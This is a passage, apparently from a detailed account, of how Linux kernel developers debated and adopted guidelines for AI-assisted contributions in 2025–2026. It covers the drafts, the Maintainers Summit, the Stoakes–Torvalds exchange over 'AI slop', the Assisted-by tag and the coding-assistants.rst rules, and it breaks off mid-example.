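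He also suggested warning companies that maintainers might start to ignore everything from a company if many of its employees sent poor patches. Maintainers had done this to the University of Minnesota in 2021, after researchers there sent deliberately faulty patches to test the review process. That incident led to the rules for researchers that Hansen's changelog cited. Stoakes had noticed that those rules were much firmer than the new draft. Rostedt said this was because the older rules dealt with something serious that had happened, while the new ones dealt with something that "might" occur.

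### The third version

Hansen posted a third version on 14 November, with a note that some of the comments had contradicted each other and he hadn't been able to use them all. The main changes since October were these:

| Subject | First version, 27 October | Third version, 14 November | Requested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| File name | development-tools | generated-content | Corbet |
| AI that wrote a sorting function | ChatGPT | A chatbot | Corbet, Ojeda |
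| AI that wrote a whole file | Gemini | A coding assistant ("a LLM" in the second version) | Corbet, Ojeda, Williams |
| Effect of the tools | They "undoubtedly improve developer productivity" | They "can increase the volume of contributions" | Brauner |
| Knowing what a tool wrote | "Critical" | "Helpful" | Neil Brown |
| Testing | Not covered | Contributors describe how they tested the patch, and with what tools | Khan |
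| Understanding the code | Something a maintainer might ask about | Something every contributor must ensure | Stoakes, Neil Brown |
| Special treatment by maintainers | Extra scrutiny | Extra scrutiny or a lower priority | Stoakes |

Christian Brauner, who maintains part of the file system code, had asked whether he was reading "an advert or kernel documentation". He also wanted to drop a sentence in the changelog that described the "shiny new AI tools" as impressive. Rostedt liked "shiny", which he took to be a little sarcastic, but the whole phrase was removed. The new wording on productivity gave Stoakes part of what he wanted, because the opening paragraph now linked the tools directly to the number of patches and the shortage of reviewers.

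Neil Brown objected to the word "critical" because a reviewer might find it helpful to know that he had used sed, but hardly needed to know. Because the draft covered all tools at once, a sentence that suited an LLM sounded absurd for a simple text replacement, so Hansen weakened it for both.

Williams had suggested "coding assistant" partly to avoid an unexplained abbreviation. Hansen used several terms, including "chatbot" and "generative AI", to cover a range of products, so the text never became quite as general as Torvalds had wanted.

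Pinchart pointed out that it was inconsistent to exempt purely mechanical changes but not Coccinelle scripts, which people often use for such changes. Hansen replied that whether to mention a tool depended on how somebody used it, and that a developer who used Coccinelle only to rename a variable need not mention it, any more than a text editor. Rostedt sided with Pinchart because he had often seen such simple changes go wrong, but Hansen kept the exemption. The third version also had no warning about volume.

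### The summit turns to code review

The Maintainers Summit met in Tokyo on 10 December 2025 and discussed AI first. Stoakes and Kosina had each proposed the subject in August, as soon as the organisers asked for topics, but Stoakes was not invited. Corbet (2025) reported on the session for LWN in *Toward a policy for machine-learning tools in kernel development*.

Levin began with a summary of the debate that he had sent to the mailing lists on 7 December. He saw some agreement on the following:

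- A person is accountable for every patch, and using an LLM doesn't change this.
- Patches that a machine produced without human involvement are unwelcome.
- Maintainers decide whether to accept machine-generated contributions.
- Contributors should disclose their tools in some way.

Stoakes had asked in November for the refusal of patches without human involvement, which went further than the board's draft. Levin then asked whether everyone agreed that LLMs were ultimately just more tools, which led to an exchange about copyright and the sign-off. He also mentioned ethical concerns about the effects of LLMs on the rest of the world. Arnd Bergmann, another maintainer, suggested distinguishing between a model that developers run on their own machines and a service that another company runs for them.

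Torvalds interrupted to say that the discussion focused too much on LLMs that write code. Little of that had happened in the kernel so far, so he considered the problems hypothetical. Developers were already using LLMs to review patches, identify security flaws and pick out fixes for the older stable kernels, and he thought these uses deserved more attention. Brauner asked who in the room used LLMs for coding, and about four people raised their hands.

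The show of hands is weak evidence about contributors in general, because it came from a small group of senior maintainers who spend much of their time on other people's patches. The problems were also not entirely hypothetical, since Levin's patch had started the debate. Torvalds was probably right about the amount of such code in December 2025, but the amount changed within months.

### Evidence that AI could review patches

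Torvalds gave the example of a patch that Andrew Morton had recently put through an automated review. He called the result "stunning" because it included all of his own objections and a few more.

Alexei Starovoitov, a maintainer of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, said automated tools at Meta produced good reviews about 60 per cent of the time. Another 20 per cent of the reviews had some good points, and fewer than 20 per cent of the comments were false alarms.

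If these rates held for 100 patches, about 80 would get a review with something useful in it, but the developer would still have to work out which comments to act on. Corbet doesn't say how many reviews there were or who judged them, and the figures don't cover bugs the tools missed. A review with one correct comment might still count as good even if it missed three bugs in the patch.

Jens Axboe, who maintains the code for disks and other storage, had been trying such tools on older patches, with similar results. He gave three human reviewers a five-line patch he knew was faulty, and none of them noticed that it tested for the opposite of the correct condition. The automated tool found the mistake, and Axboe said that "AI always catches that stuff".

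That suggests that a tool can catch an error that several careful people overlook, but it is a single patch, and the error was relatively easy for a tool to find. It fits within a few lines, unlike the bugs Viro had described, where the code is wrong only because of something in another file. Old patches are also an easy test if somebody has since published the correction, because the model's training data may include it.

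In the LWN discussion where Viro doubted that AI could review code, a reader called shemminger wrote in September that he had tried the existing tools a few times and found the results "wildly disappointing". He said they gave vague advice, such as asking for more error checking without saying where, and missed common kinds of failure. He suspected that generic AI couldn't tell what was important. Ts'o told the summit that he got generally good reviews from Gemini, at fairly low cost, using prompts that the kernel developer Chris Mason had originally written for Claude. Those prompts were written specially for the kernel, which may explain some of the difference between his results and shemminger's.

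Starovoitov valued the reviews even when they were wrong, because they contained good questions. Developers answered those questions although they knew they were replying to a bot, and he said their answers could help improve the models.

Torvalds saw this as a possible solution to the shortage of reviewers that developers had complained about for years. He expected LLMs to start submitting kernel code at some point, and said the project would then really need automated systems to review it. This was the closest the meeting came to answering Stoakes's worry about asymmetry, since software might reduce the work of checking patches as well as writing them. On the evidence presented, though, review software could assist maintainers but not yet replace them.

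### Cost, access and BitKeeper

Ryabitsev had tried some of these systems and found them far too expensive. Ts'o said the cost depended on how people used them. AI companies charge by the amount of text a model processes, and working from a set of review rules instead of giving the model the entire kernel cuts that amount by a factor of at least five.

Even a dollar a patch adds up for an unpaid contributor, and Khan was concerned that most of the work on AI review was happening inside companies. She said twice that not all developers would have the same access to it. Brauner thought employers would have to pay, or the Linux Foundation might offer a review service to everyone. Such a service would help contributors without an employer, but the project would still depend on whichever company supplied the model.

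Mark Brown worried about making contributors run their patches through proprietary software, since some would certainly object. Axboe suggested that maintainers run the tools instead. Contributors would then not need an account with an AI company, but the maintainer or the maintainer's employer would have to pay for the reviews.

Corbet reminded the meeting of BitKeeper, a proprietary version-control program that Torvalds had used for the kernel since 2002. Its owner let kernel developers use it for free but withdrew the offer in 2005, so Torvalds had to write Git to replace it. Corbet expected something similar with AI, because the companies behind the models would have to raise their prices considerably to have any chance of meeting their revenue targets. If the kernel had come to rely on the models by then, development would suffer.

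Torvalds called this a "non-argument". He said the developers had managed without the tools until then, and would be back where they were if they lost them. In the meantime, he thought they should take advantage of an industry willing to waste billions of dollars to get people to use its products, even if that lasted only a couple of years.

This works only if kernel developers can still manage without the tools. Starovoitov said problems at GitHub had recently stopped the BPF reviews for three days. It "felt devastating", he said, and he had waited for the service to return because it reviewed patches better than he did. Torvalds's own forecast also weakens his answer. If LLMs come to write many of the patches and other LLMs check them, a price rise that stops only the checking would leave maintainers with far more patches than they had in 2025. A large company could keep paying for its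 developers' coding assistants after a volunteer maintainer had given up automated review, though Torvalds would be right if the two uses became unaffordable together, which might happen.

### Disclosure without hard rules

Levin then asked whether contributors should have to add the proposed Assisted-by tag for every tool or only for LLMs. Torvalds first discussed reviews, saying he would like links to those written by LLMs but saw no need for a special tag. Ts'o agreed, because people have to read a review to see whether it makes sense, but noted that many of the LLM reviews were never made public. Starovoitov said the BPF reviews were public because the system emailed them as replies to the patches.

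Cook didn't mind which tag the project chose for patches and just wanted to know what to write. Torvalds answered that there didn't have to be a tag, because contributors could put the information in the changelog. Ryabitsev preferred it below the "---" line, and Bergmann preferred the changelog. After five months, the developers were still divided over the same places to put it. Torvalds accused them of overthinking it. He wanted the project to encourage disclosure and try different approaches to see what worked, without hard rules about the form.

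Ts'o warned that the project couldn't count on people to disclose, because some might want to lie. Williams thought a rule would at least show that the community valued transparency. Levin pointed out that the tools themselves would follow a disclosure rule if the documentation contained one, and Williams then suggested a rule that every changelog should mention leprechauns.

Levin's point holds only if the assistant reads the documentation and writes the changelog itself, and he had said in July that most LLMs skipped the documentation. A contributor can also delete a tag the assistant added.

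Before the session ended, Levin promised to add the Assisted-by tag to the documentation as a request to AI tools, which he did not intend to enforce. He sent the patch later that month as *[PATCH] README* and said it followed the consensus reached at the summit. The kernel developers now had to reconcile two drafts. Hansen had asked people to explain in their own words how they had used any tool, while Levin had asked AI tools to identify themselves in a standard tag.

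## Torvalds, Stoakes and the final wording, January 2026

The board's guidelines went back to the mailing lists on 6 January 2026. This was the fourth version, although Hansen, in *[PATCH] [v3] Documentation*, mistakenly numbered it the third. It differed from the November text only in minor details of wording and layout. Eight developers had already approved it. Paul McKenney, another kernel developer, approved it the next day because maintainers could ask how a model was trained, which addressed his copyright concerns.

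Stoakes then replied. The discussion ran to 74 messages in six days. Stoakes wrote 29 of them and Torvalds wrote one, which was the message the press reported.

### Stoakes's case against the draft

Stoakes pointed out that Hansen had ignored two of his earlier proposals, and made the case again. He thought LLMs were "something entirely new" because a person who knows little or nothing about the kernel can use one to produce a complete series of patches, ready to send. He had already described in November how this favours the sender over the maintainer. He now said memory management was especially exposed because patches there go in unless a reviewer objects. If every patch needed approval, a flood of them would mostly cause delays, but under the custom he described, it could also put code that nobody has read into the kernel.

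He also returned to his November complaint about the words "Reject it outright", which the draft presented as an option for any contribution. He said kernel developers frown on anyone who refuses a series without a technical reason. Trivial fixes are an exception, he said, but an LLM can produce a new feature, and other developers expect a maintainer to give its author a reasoned answer.

He therefore wanted the document to make plain that LLMs let people send complete patches without expertise, and that maintainers may refuse a series out of hand if they suspect AI slop. He wanted to be able to cite it when he turned such a series down. He wrote that the existing draft was little use for that because it "tries very hard to say 'NOP'", the name of a processor instruction that does nothing.

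Rostedt asked whether slop had become a real problem for the kernel yet. Stoakes said it was becoming one, and he was seeing more of it in submissions. Rostedt also thought that a maintainer could easily find technical reasons for rejecting slop. Stoakes answered that this was the problem, because finding those reasons means reading the patches. If a series has 15 patches and each takes 20 minutes to read, a properly reasoned refusal takes the maintainer five hours, though the sender may have spent only a few minutes on the series.

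### The case for leaving the draft alone

Hansen wanted to keep the rules simple and thought the existing ones were working for now. He accepted that this could change any day if a tool came along that was better at "spamming patches at us". He also didn't see how to reconcile the view that LLMs are just another tool with the view that they aren't.

He already felt free to refuse patches outright. If somebody sent him a correction generated by the kernel's style checker, for a file where the checker had misled him many times, he would refuse it, saying only that he didn't trust the checker's output there. Stoakes replied that such a patch is trivial and easy to recognise, unlike a patch series generated by an LLM.

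Rostedt said that a decade on the Technical Advisory Board had taught him to write rules for what is happening rather than what people fear, especially when the rules are easy to update. Stoakes had little faith that anyone would update them quickly enough. James Bottomley compared AI to a chainsaw, which is still a tool even though people can use it to deforest the Amazon. He said the project could change course if AI caused far more problems than it solved, as it had after trying to compile the kernel as C++. Stoakes answered that the kernel's existing norms were designed for much less powerful tools, which he compared to spoons.

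Andrew Lunn, who reviews networking patches, gave the best evidence that maintainers already refused patches in bulk. When a newcomer sends a batch of poor patches, he dismisses all but one and helps the author fix that one, hoping they will apply the lessons to the rest. Some newcomers become developers this way, and others give up. Stoakes said that memory management didn't work like this. Both were probably right about their own areas, and the difference is a reason to put the permission to refuse patches in bulk in writing, because a memory management maintainer can't justify a refusal by citing what networking reviewers do.

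Dan Williams raised a different objection, asking whether "hunting for slop" was good for the project and what would happen when an accusation turned out to be false. Maintainers could already tell senders that they didn't trust them to maintain the code long term, which he thought gave senders more to act on than being told their work was AI slop. Stoakes agreed that nobody wanted a witch hunt and said he meant only very clear cases.

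### Torvalds's reply of 7 January

Stoakes had written that calling LLMs just another tool amounted to saying that the kernel was immune to the damage they had done elsewhere, which seemed to him "a silly position". Torvalds answered that Stoakes's position was the silly one. His argument went like this:

1. People who send AI slop won't label it as AI-generated.
2. Documentation is therefore for people acting in good faith.
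3. It follows that no document can solve the slop problem, and anyone who thinks otherwise is naive or wants to "make a statement".
4. Kernel documentation shouldn't make statements about AI. Some people expect it to bring disaster and others expect it to revolutionise software engineering, and he didn't want the kernel's documents to support either camp.
5. The guidelines should therefore treat AI as "just a tool".

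In January he decided what the document should leave out by comparing AI with other tools, as he had done in November when deciding what a contributor should write in a changelog.

Torvalds was trying AI tools himself. That month he published AudioNoise, a hobby project with simple digital audio effects like those in guitar pedals. According to its description, he had Google's coding assistant Antigravity write the program that displays the sound samples, which is in Python, a language he doesn't know well. At worst, a bug in that program would probably show a wrong picture on his screen. The kernel guidelines set a higher standard than he applied there, since a contributor has to understand the whole patch.

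### Refusing patches doesn't depend on honest labels

Torvalds was right that a disclosure rule can't stop people who are willing to hide their use of AI, a point Ts'o had made in November and at the summit. But Stoakes was also asking for authority to refuse patches, which a maintainer can use whether or not the sender has admitted using AI. Stoakes mentioned some signs that a maintainer might go by, such as a person with no previous kernel work sending several patch series at once, or being unable to answer a simple question about the code.

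The principle that documents are for good actors supports Stoakes's request, because a rule about refusals is also addressed to maintainers, who act in good faith and read the documentation. Laurent Pinchart, who had been following the discussion without taking part, thought the message to maintainers was the most important part of the proposal. He wondered whether some maintainers increasingly feared that others would force or overrule them.

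Dan Carpenter, a kernel developer who sends many fixes for bugs found by automatic code checkers, questioned whether the senders of slop were bad actors. In the cases he had seen, somebody noticed a "TODO" comment in a file and thought AI could do the job. They sent the result because it compiled, the formatting was correct and the changelog was confidently worded. He also imagined a team of AI developers with no kernel experience who believed they were helping. People like that might follow a clear instruction if they saw it. Rostedt answered that they were exactly the people who wouldn't read the document. Both were relying on personal experience, but Carpenter's examples show that dishonesty isn't the only source of slop.

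Carpenter had also run into the problem Hildenbrand predicted in 2025. He had asked a contributor how they knew a claim in their patch was true. The next version came with a long AI-written explanation that cited a specification the AI had made up.

Calling an LLM "just a tool" is neutral about whether AI is good for software, but it implies that LLMs don't need their own rules, which was the point Stoakes and Torvalds disagreed on. Rostedt didn't believe that AI was just another tool, but he wanted this document to treat it as one because the document also covered simple scripts and style checkers, and people who used those might otherwise think it didn't apply to them. He suggested that Stoakes write a separate document about slop.

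Stoakes replied to Torvalds on 8 January that he wasn't naive enough to think a document would solve the problem. He wanted to prevent the headlines he had warned about since July and to have a text to cite when he rejected a patch series. He added that he was quite optimistic about AI in some areas, especially code review.

### How the developers agreed on a text

Fourteen minutes after Torvalds's message, Hansen told the list that he had been chatting with Stoakes online. He had thought Stoakes wanted a very different document, but the changes now sounded much more modest. Stoakes posted them the next day as an eight-line addition, though he doubted Torvalds would accept it. He and the others then rewrote it over two days.

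| Proposed wording | From | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers "will not tolerate 'slop'" | Stoakes | Dropped |
| A tool's output can be "incorrect or inappropriate" | Bottomley | Kept |
| Extra scrutiny for a series generated "entirely automatically" | Stoakes | Changed to scrutiny in proportion to how much was generated, after Hansen objected |
| People who can't defend their changes should not submit them | Axboe | Kept |
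| Maintainers may reject such a series without detailed review | Stoakes | Kept |
| An opening paragraph that ends "NO AI SLOP!" | Carpenter | Not adopted |

Hansen objected to "entirely automatically" because a sender who had written one small part by hand could claim the rule didn't apply. Jens Axboe's sentence replaced a milder one that had only warned of rejection. He said he had "ZERO interest" in code from someone who didn't understand it, and that it would be better if such people didn't waste anyone's time.

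The word "slop" caused the most argument. Levin asked at what point an innocent mistake becomes slop. Serge Hallyn, another developer, said he could only guess what Stoakes meant by it, and Matthew Wilcox replied that Merriam-Webster had just made it the word of the year. Bottomley answered that such words fade, and doubted that anyone under 30 still knew "chad", the word of the year for 2000. He also thought the phrase gave readers nothing to act on. Carpenter defined slop without mentioning AI, as what people send when they have produced more patches than they have time to check. But Rostedt agreed with Bottomley that slang didn't belong in the document, and Stoakes gave up the word to save the rest.

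Levin also asked why they should repeat a rule already in the documentation. An older guide for newcomers says people must understand the code before they change it, and Hansen's draft had a similar sentence. Levin wondered whether the purpose was to put the rule in front of the media. Stoakes said the purpose was emphasis. The draft was full of "can" and "might", and one line was about helping a maintainer "feel comfortable" that the sender understood the code. He thought it read like a polite request. Miguel Ojeda thought the obligation was already clear, but he didn't mind more direct wording.

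Andrew Morton, who maintains memory management alongside Stoakes, was less worried and preferred to wait until a problem appeared. He hadn't yet seen LLMs produce useful kernel changes, but they seemed useful to him for finding bugs, and he didn't want the new rules to discourage bug reports. If somebody sent him a poor AI-written fix for a real bug, he would thank them for the report, delete the patch and fix the bug himself.

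Rostedt approved Stoakes's revised text on 9 January. Hansen accepted it on 12 January and posted version 5 the same day.

### What maintainers may do

In the notes to version 5, Hansen, in *[PATCH] [v5] Documentation*, described the new passage as "very close" to what Stoakes had written. Hansen said it was for people who feared the document wouldn't let maintainers act forcefully enough against AI slop. The word "slop" appears in the notes but not in the guidelines themselves.

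The passage follows a list of options that had been in the draft since October. In the final version a maintainer might:

- **Treat the contribution like any other.** Nothing in the document obliges a maintainer to be suspicious of a tool.
- **Reject it outright.** The list sets no conditions for this.
- **Give it extra scrutiny or a lower priority.** A maintainer with a full inbox can review human-written patches first.
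- **Suggest a better prompt.** The maintainer corrects the instruction instead of commenting on individual lines, and the contributor runs the tool again. This is only practical if the contributor has disclosed the prompt.
- **Ask for special steps.** The contributor may have to explain how the model was trained, which bears on copyright. Version 6 added that a maintainer may also ask for extra testing.
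- **Ask for a fuller explanation.** The maintainer can keep asking until the contributor has shown that they understand the code. Version 5 replaced "feel comfortable" with "be assured" here.

Under Stoakes's addition, contributors should expect more scrutiny the more of their work a tool generated. They have to understand and be able to defend everything they send. If they send work they can't defend, maintainers "are entitled to reject your series without detailed review".

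"Reject it outright" had been there all along, but the addition gives a reason for the refusal. A maintainer can now refuse code because the sender can't explain it, without having to find a technical fault. In the example of the 15 patches, one unanswered question about the third patch would justify refusing all of them, and the maintainer could link to the rule. This also answers part of Williams's objection about false accusations, since the maintainer doesn't have to claim that AI wrote anything.

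Stoakes got only part of what he had asked for. The passage doesn't mention LLMs, and it allows refusal on the ground that the sender lacks understanding, whereas he had wanted suspicion of slop to be enough. A maintainer who relies on it may have to ask at least one question, which the sender can paste into an LLM, as Carpenter's contributor apparently did. A maintainer who is sure without asking can still use the unconditional option in the list, but that relies on general discretion, which Stoakes thought too weak.

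The wording also gave Torvalds what he had insisted on. He had objected to an AI statement in the documentation, and the addition did not need one. The rule that contributors must understand and defend their work opens with "As with the output of any tooling", so it applies equally to work done with a style checker. Michael Tsirkin, who had seen plenty of slop from people running the style checker, was especially happy with those words. Torvalds didn't write again in either discussion, and he merged the text in February.

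### Versions 5 and 6

Carpenter, who had wanted the harshest text, found the result more "sinister" in context than his own proposal, particularly the demand that people defend everything. He suggested asking contributors to review their own patches carefully, and to get help first if they lacked the expertise. His text also said that every patch needs careful review from several people.

Stoakes objected that this would undo the purpose of the addition, because somebody who sent 500 generated patches would now be entitled to a careful review of each one. He also thought that an incompetent sender would happily claim to have reviewed the patches, so understanding was a clearer test. Hansen found most of Carpenter's advice sound but too general for a document about tools, though it prompted him to add the line about extra testing.

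Williams wanted no more changes to the guidelines but liked Carpenter's idea for the kernel's general instructions. He suggested that contributors should show they could review a change as complex as their own before expecting others to spend time on theirs. Levin answered that from Linux 6.12 to 6.18, 1,902 people, a third of all authors, had contributed a single commit, and only 177 of them were named in a "Reviewed-by" tag. Requiring such a tag would have prevented about nine in ten of them from sending their patch.

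Williams replied that he hadn't meant to require a tag and didn't want to lose these newcomers. Rostedt asked whether all those patches had come from tools, and said he trusted newcomers who had reported real bugs more than those who put their names to reviews. Bottomley expected that a requirement would lead to sham reviews, and thought a clear changelog was the best sign that an author understood the code. Alexei Starovoitov supported the idea. The BPF and networking developers already publish rankings of who reviews the most, to encourage people who want their patches merged faster to help with reviews. None of this went into the guidelines.

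Stoakes added his "Reviewed-by" to version 5 on 13 January. The text needed the approval of Corbet, the documentation maintainer, who was satisfied with its substance. He asked Hansen to remove a mention of "AI" from the introduction to the list of minor uses that need no disclosure, because most of those uses had nothing to do with AI. He also said he would be highly reluctant to accept later changes without broad agreement among the developers.

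Hansen posted version 6 on 19 January. The Linux kernel documentation's *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/generated-content.rst* records the line on extra testing, Corbet's correction and a clearer sentence encouraging people to mention even minor tool use. It lists twelve developers who had reviewed the text, with Stoakes last. According to the commit log in the Linux kernel documentation, the file had changed only once more by September 2026. Stoakes added a link to the companion document for AI assistants in July, leaving the passage on maintainers' powers unchanged.

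### What the press reported

By then the story had been in the news for more than a week. The Register, a British technology site, covered the exchange on 8 January, and Stoakes called its article inaccurate. Phoronix's *The AI Slop Issue Is NOT Going To Be Solved With Documentation* (2026) took its headline from Torvalds's email, though its opening lines correctly described a dispute over whether to focus on tools in general. PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop* went further and reported that Torvalds wanted no kernel documentation to mention AI. But he had rejected an "AI statement", and the guidelines he later merged refer to generative AI.

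Slashdot's *Torvalds Tells Kernel Devs To Stop Debating AI Slop* (2026) was the fullest of these summaries. It mentioned that Stoakes wanted maintainers to be able to reject suspected slop outright. But it appeared on 9 January, three days before Hansen accepted the compromise, so readers could easily conclude that Torvalds had refused the request. The headline was also out of date, since the developers were still debating, and 64 of the 74 messages came after Torvalds's.

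Stoakes complained that the coverage made Torvalds appear to say that AI tools were fine and that anyone who disagreed was stupid, which Torvalds had not said. Rostedt was less concerned. He had read the comments under the articles, and most commenters seemed to think AI was overhyped.

When Stoakes's change looked likely to be accepted, he wrote, under the name ljs, that it was "emphatic enough" for his purposes. He asked, without much hope, whether The Register would follow up. Somebody replied that a patch from a person nobody knew wouldn't make headlines.

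## The two documents and their release with Linux 7.0, December 2025 to April 2026

While other developers argued over the guidelines for people, Levin's text for AI tools was accepted with almost no comment. He posted it in mid-December 2025 as a 33-line addition to the README, usually the first file people open in the kernel source. The README already directed maintainers, hardware vendors and other readers to the documents they needed, and Levin added AI coding assistants to those readers.

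Corbet replied on 22 December that he expected the new material to grow until it dominated a file "intended for humans". He suggested moving it to a separate file and using a single line in the README to tell the tools to follow it. Levin posted that version the next day as coding-assistants.rst, though he kept about ten lines in the README. Corbet said he would apply it "if nobody screams", and on 6 January he reported that nobody had and added it to his tree. The board's guidelines went back to the mailing lists the same day and started the 74-message argument.

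The silence is weak evidence of agreement, because the two weeks included Christmas and New Year. The board's guidelines listed twelve reviewers when Corbet accepted them, but the commit that added Levin's file (Levin 2025, *docs*) had only Levin's sign-off and Corbet's, even though the file introduced the Assisted-by tag and developers had been arguing about tags since July.

Levin also changed the rules when he moved them. In the README version, the person submitting AI-assisted code was responsible only for the sign-off. The new file listed four duties, and the last, taking "full responsibility for the contribution", became the best-known part of the policy. He also corrected the licensing rule. The README version required all contributions to comply with "GPL-2.0-only licensing", which on a strict reading would have excluded the graphics drivers under the MIT licence. The new file required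 only that code be compatible with the GPL. Nobody in the thread mentioned either change.

### February or April?

The commit history gives a date for each step.

| Step | AI tools: coding-assistants.rst | Contributors: generated-content.rst |
|---|---|---|
| Final version posted | 23 December 2025 | 19 January 2026 |
| Added to Corbet's documentation tree | 6 January 2026 | 20 January 2026 |
| Corbet asks Torvalds to pull it | 9 February 2026 | 9 February 2026 |
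| Torvalds merges it into mainline | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 |
| Released in Linux 7.0 | 12 April 2026 | 12 April 2026 |

The merge date comes from the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* and the matching log for the guidelines. The two AI documents were part of an ordinary documentation merge. Corbet (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Documentation for 7.0*, described "a slightly calmer cycle for docs" with changes to 227 files, and listed the two documents together as one item in his summary.

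Torvalds didn't mention either document when he announced the release on 12 April, but he did mention AI. The last week had brought many small fixes, and Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.0*, suspected that AI tools would keep finding "corner cases" for a while, so such fixes might be the "new normal".

The developers had settled the text in January, and it had been in mainline for 61 days when 7.0 came out, but Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* reported that the project had established its policy "this week". Neowin's *Linux kernel allows AI-assisted code, as long as you follow these rules* called the file "relatively recent" and said it had been going around Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, which is a likely reason for the burst of attention. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), published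 the day after the release, had the dates right and reported that Levin's promised text had shipped with 7.0.

Developers were using the tag before the release, and by 11 March one of them had reported a problem with it. The text of Levin's file did not change between the merge and the release, and it was still the same in 7.0.10, the tenth update to Linux 7.0.

Linux 7.0 also contained a third set of instructions for AI tools, which drew much less attention. Torvalds merged it late in the test period, as a change to the page on reporting security bugs. In the Linux kernel history, Kroah-Hartman explained that the number of reports had risen dramatically in the previous few weeks. He hoped the new text would tell AI tools, and "any users that actually read the documentation", how to write better reports.

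### The rules for AI tools

Levin addressed his notice in the README to AI tools, saying that an LLM or coding assistant "MUST read and follow" coding-assistants.rst before contributing to the kernel. That file, published on the kernel's website as *AI Coding Assistants*, is 59 lines long and is for both AI tools and the developers who use them.

It begins by referring AI tools to three existing documents, on the development process, coding style and submitting patches. The usual licensing rules also apply. Code must be compatible with version 2 of the GPL, and files need the appropriate SPDX identifier, a one-line comment that names the licence in a standard machine-readable form.

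The next rule repeats one from Levin's July 2025 proposal, that AI agents "MUST NOT" add Signed-off-by tags. The human submitter is responsible for:

- reviewing all AI-generated code;
- ensuring that it complies with the licensing requirements;
- adding their own Signed-off-by tag;
- taking full responsibility for the contribution.

The requirements to review all the code and take full responsibility for it go further than the Developer Certificate of Origin. They come close to Rostedt's earlier position that a sign-off should mean the submitter understands the code and can fix it.

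The last rule is about the tag. Contributions "should include" a line in this form:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The agent is the AI tool, and the version identifies the model it ran on. The square brackets mark optional entries for specialised analysis tools, such as Coccinelle or the code checkers sparse and smatch. Contributors should leave out basic tools such as compilers and editors. Levin's example is "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse".

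The only reason he gave for the tag was that it "helps track the evolving role of AI in the development process". The file does not mention tracing copied code or recurring bugs, which had been the main arguments for a tag in 2025. Even if some people forget the tag, counting it still gives a rough minimum for the number of AI-assisted patches.

### What nobody enforces

In technical standards, a capitalised "MUST NOT" commonly marks an absolute ban, while "SHOULD" allows exceptions for a good reason. Levin didn't cite that convention, but he used capitals in the file only for the ban on AI sign-offs. Maintainers can also detect violations of some rules more easily than others.

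| Rule | Wording | Can a maintainer check? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents don't sign off | "MUST NOT" | Only if the agent signs in its own name |
| Code is compatible with the GPL | "must" | The licence line, yes; the origin of the code, hardly ever |
| The submitter reviews all AI-generated code | "is responsible for" | Only by asking questions |
| The patch has an Assisted-by tag | "should" | The format, yes; a missing tag, no |
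| AI tools follow the normal process and coding style | "should" | Mostly, as with any patch |

Even the ban on AI sign-offs is easy to break without anyone noticing. Git can add a sign-off automatically, using the name and email address in the developer's settings. If a coding assistant uses this feature on the developer's computer, the sign-off looks exactly like one the developer added. The ban therefore depends on the assistant following it and on the developer checking.

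The notice in the README makes it unclear whether disclosure is mandatory. Levin listed attribution there among the "essential requirements" that all AI tools must comply with, but according to the file itself, contributions "should" include the tag. A coding assistant that takes the README literally has to add the tag, while a person who reads only the file could treat it as strong advice.

Corbet took the stricter view. At the end of March, Corbet, in *[PATCH] docs*, wrote "We now require disclosure of the use of coding assistants" after noticing that the kernel's main guide to submitting patches didn't mention it. His proposed paragraph, which was in the guide by July, said that contributors "need to" add the tag and that leaving it out "may impede the acceptance of your work". At the summit in December, Torvalds had wanted no hard rules about the form of disclosure and Levin had promised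 only a request, and nobody had announced a decision to go further.

The kernel's own software didn't yet support the tag either. Contributors are supposed to run their patches through checkpatch, the kernel's style checker, which flagged every Assisted-by line with a warning that the tag was non-standard and an error because the text after it was not an email address. Levin (2026), in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch* posted a correction on 11 March. Bommarito (2026), in *[PATCH] checkpatch* offered another on 8 April and learned that Levin's was already in linux-next. Linux 7.0 came out four days later, so it probably shipped with a checker that treated the documented tag as an error.

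Two more developers wrote corrections and disagreed with Levin about the format. Levin's version of the checker warns if the name before the colon contains a space. The patch by Hung, in *[PATCH] checkpatch* was tagged "GitHub Copilot:claude-sonnet-4.6", which would fail that test. Wentland (2026), in *[PATCH v2] scripts/checkpatch* wanted the checker to accept such names and gave "GitHub Copilot:Claude Opus 4.6" as a valid example. But spaces also separate the optional tools at the end of the line, so a simple program would parse "Opus" and "4.6" as two code-checking tools. Anyone counting patches by model would have to clean up such lines first.

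### The guidelines for contributors

The disclosure rules in the board's guidelines, generated-content.rst, had changed little since the November draft. They still cover any tool, whether or not it uses AI, and the examples are nearly the same as in October. Contributors should disclose an AI-written function or changelog, or a translated changelog, but needn't disclose spelling corrections or a renamed variable. When in doubt, they should disclose.

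The guidelines give two reasons for naming a tool that only found the problem: the tool deserves credit, and other developers may want to use it. Both reasons fit the board's intention to write about tools in general, and neither has much to do with slop or copyright.

The main disclosure rule is to be open about where the content came from. The Linux kernel documentation suggests that cover letters and changelogs describe the tools, the prompts or other input, the parts of the patch the tools affected, and the testing.

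The suggestions follow the words "You can be more transparent by adding information like this", so they are advice on how to follow the rule. A contributor who writes only "An LLM helped with this patch" has been unhelpful but hasn't clearly broken the rule. Hansen wrote "Please show your work" in *Documentation*, the commit that added the file. The maintainer who receives the patch can always ask for more information, or refuse the patch under the passage that Stoakes had helped to write.

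### An example

Suppose Maria Lind wants a temperature-sensor driver to report its readings in the order the sensor took them. She asks Claude for a function that sorts the readings, and she rewrites the part that handles an empty list. She then writes, by hand, a second patch that makes the driver call the new function. She checks both patches with sparse, a tool that looks for mistakes in code without running it.

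The changelog of her first patch would end with these tags:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-sonnet-4.6 sparse
Signed-off-by: Maria Lind <maria@example.org>
```

She adds the sign-off herself. The second patch needs only the sign-off, because AI played no part in it and the tag's format doesn't allow a checker to be listed alone.

Her cover letter might read:

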